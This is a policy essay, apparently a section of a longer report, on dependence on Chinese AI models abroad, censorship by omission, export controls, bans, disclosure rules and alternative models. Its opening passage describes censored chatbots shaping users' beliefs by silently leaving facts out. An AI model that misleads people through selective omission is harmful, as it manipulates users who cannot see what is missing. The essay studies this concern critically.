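A censored model can also influence people by leaving things out. This works even when the conversation offers no occasion to argue for a position, and it gives the user no claim to dispute. Someone who asks about Xinjiang's economy and gets a pleasant answer about cotton and tourism has no reason to suspect that anyone is trying to persuade them.

People are bad at allowing for information they can't see. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them mainly the numbers that agreed with their guess, and they knew it would. Suppose someone sees 130, guesses high, and is then shown 110, 130 and 150. The two missing numbers must be below 100,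 so each is 70 on average, and the best estimate for all six is 110. Someone who forgets the missing numbers will average the four visible ones and answer 130. Many participants consistently made this mistake. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see reduced it by about half.

Enke's participants knew the computer's rule for hiding numbers. A chatbot's users usually don't know that it has hidden anything, so they will probably find it even harder to correct for the missing information.

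Censorship can also stop people from looking for what they are missing. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet controls. Fewer than 5 per cent of those who received no further encouragement used them to read foreign news, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* Other students also got newsletters about foreign websites and small prizes for answering news quizzes. They began to read the New York Times in Chinese and continued after the prizes ended. They became 42 per cent more likely to know about the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, and their trust in the Chinese government fell by 21 per cent.

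These students had grown up with censorship in nearly every source they used. A Kenyan who asks DeepSeek about Hong Kong can find an uncensored account with one search, and an omission doesn't erase what a person already knows. Chatbot censorship should therefore matter most to people who know little about a subject and rely on one chatbot for it. None of these experiments gave foreigners a censored Chinese model and measured what they believed afterwards, so the size of the effect is unknown.

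### What China could withdraw or change

Beijing's power over foreign users depends on how they get their AI.

| What a foreign user relies on | What Beijing or the supplier could do | What the user would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Nothing to existing copies | The whole model |
| Future versions of an open model | Stop publishing them, or change their content or licence | The older versions |
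| A hosted service | Cut it off, raise the price or change the answers | Nothing until the user finds another provider |
| A contract with a Chinese cloud company | Cut off computing power and stored data | Backups kept elsewhere |
| Chinese AI chips | Stop deliveries, repairs and software updates | The installed chips, until they fail or become outdated |

A downloaded model loses value as better ones appear, so a company that relies on Qwen also relies on Alibaba to keep releasing new versions. In July 2026 Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Hsiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that such limits would mirror recent American ones.

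On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models containing restricted technology that are deployed on computers abroad, but not access through a programming interface. Days later, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). So Beijing has not ruled out open release. But the proposal would restrict deployment abroad, which gives China the least power over foreign users, and exempt access through an interface, which gives it the most.

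In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, and said that China had begun to make money from it. The October proposal only partly fits that account. A government that wanted foreigners to depend on its free models would have little reason to restrict those models, unless it thought enough foreigners already depended on them. Beijing may simply want to keep valuable technology away from rivals, as Washington does.

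The chairmen behind the report compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress eventually provided about $5 billion to replace it. The comparison helps explain how dependence builds up, but it overstates how hard dependence is to end. Replacing Huawei's equipment meant sending crews to thousands of masts, whereas a company can replace a model by installing another file. The company must still repeat its fine-tuning and tests, and an old model may remain unnoticed inside a supplier's product.

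A threat to cut users off also works only if they have no alternative. If DeepSeek closed its service to Kenya, Kenyans could use an American service or run a downloaded model, and DeepSeek would lose customers. Chips are harder to replace because few companies make good ones. That gives more power to Washington than to Beijing, as the American rule Johnson reported in November shows.

### Whether Chinese rules spread with Chinese AI

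In July 2025 Beijing released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan setting out the international rules it would like. It wants the United Nations at the centre and countries free to develop AI "in line with their national conditions", as Wang quotes the plan. That month Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Governments might join it for training, cheap technology or good relations with China, so membership wouldn't show that they had accepted Chinese ideas about speech.

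Joint statements are weak evidence for the same reason. Wang cites a China–Africa action plan for 2025 to 2027 in which the African side endorses the one-China principle and promises "firm support" on China's core interests. But nearly every African government had recognised Beijing instead of Taipei long before DeepSeek released its models.

Votes at the United Nations are also weak evidence about Beijing's influence. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their AI skills. Both passed without a vote, and each government supported the other's text. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Many of the countries that voted with China were American allies.

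Laws would be better evidence, because a government has to live with their effects. Kazakhstan, which bought filtering equipment from the Chinese company Geedge, passed an AI law in November 2025, and Vietnam followed in December. Both laws sort AI systems by risk, an approach best known from the European Union, so an authoritarian government can evidently buy Chinese technology and still borrow AI rules from Europe. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law was much more like China's, with rules on removing content and storing data locally. It came years before Chinese chatbots, so a government can evidently borrow China's rules on speech without its AI.

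DeepSeek's largest shares of use outside China are in countries such as Belarus, Cuba and Russia, which already restricted speech severely. To show that adoption spreads Chinese rules, researchers would need to find countries that tightened their speech laws after adopting Chinese AI, while similar countries without it did not. Wang doesn't make this comparison, but her argument that Beijing's language makes state control of information more respectable could still be right.

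Many users of Chinese models take no interest in the politics. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* quotes a Reddit user who said that China's internal matters were not their concern and that they "would just like some computer plz". Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses mostly need answers to questions like "Where is my order?" People who choose a model for such reasons aren't adopting the Party's worldview, but they are also unlikely to check the model's politics before someone puts it in a school.

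### Bans and limits

Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic, Taiwan, and many American agencies and states are among those that have banned DeepSeek from official devices. These bans address the risk that a Chinese provider could read what officials type. South Korea's finding that DeepSeek sent users' prompts to another Chinese company supports the bans, and they cause little inconvenience because officials can use something else. Germany asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores, which would also take it away from people who have no sensitive information to protect.

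Limits on open-weight models are harder to justify on the evidence so far. American officials considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says this would in effect block American access to their technology. However, the list is meant to control what Americans send to a company, so it is poorly suited to controlling a file they have already downloaded. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not listed any of these companies over distillation by mid-October and was relying instead on procurement bans, technical defences and competition.

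A limit could reduce future dependence by discouraging companies from building on Chinese models. It couldn't recall existing copies (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). American companies would have to pay more for AI or accept weaker models, while their foreign competitors could go on using Qwen. The First Amendment might also be an obstacle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

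Uncertainty about the rules also causes problems. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, told Albergotti that staff in regulated industries were "stuck in paralysis" over Chinese models.

### Disclosure and testing

In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies say publicly that they use Chinese models. Under the plan, Airbnb, for example, would have to mention Qwen on its website, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger Beijing or American industry.

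Disclosure would help customers and regulators find hidden dependence, as in the case of Cursor's Composer 2. It would probably do less to protect people from persuasion, since Liu and colleagues found that labelling a chatbot as Chinese didn't make it less persuasive. A more specific warning might work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation made people harder to persuade, and Enke's reminder worked by drawing attention to what was missing. A school's chatbot could tell pupils that it may leave out facts about Chinese politics, but the same notice on Airbnb's refund service would embarrass the company without helping customers.

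Testing a model before purchase addresses slant directly, whoever developed the model. The main drawback is that a ministry needs staff who know the subject and the local language, and must repeat the test after every update.

### American, allied and national alternatives

The House committee found that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete with Chinese ones on price and performance, and made building one its first recommendation. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The success of gpt-oss-120b suggests that people would use such models. This approach leaves people free to choose, but it costs public money if companies can't profit from free models. Rivals and criminals can also download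 an American open model.

Washington is also promoting American AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an export programme in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a package of chips, models, security and applications, with help from federal lenders. The government has also announced a Tech Corps of volunteers to help people abroad adopt American models. Huawei's partnerships in Africa suggest that packages and local help win users. But a country that buys the whole package will depend more on the United States than it would on China if it downloaded Qwen, and this year's brief ban on foreign access to Claude Fable 5 gave buyers a reason to hesitate.

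Some countries would rather not depend on American or Chinese AI. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained a model called Apertus from scratch and released it in September 2025 with its weights, data and code, so anyone can check what it learned from. It is well behind the best American and Chinese models, and few countries have a supercomputer available to train their own. Adapting a foreign open model, as Singapore has done, is much cheaper, but the adapted model may keep any slant in the original. In a second Stanford paper, published in July 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues advised governments to manage their dependence on foreign AI rather than try to become fully self-sufficient. A ministry could do this by keeping a second model, from another country, tested and ready to install.
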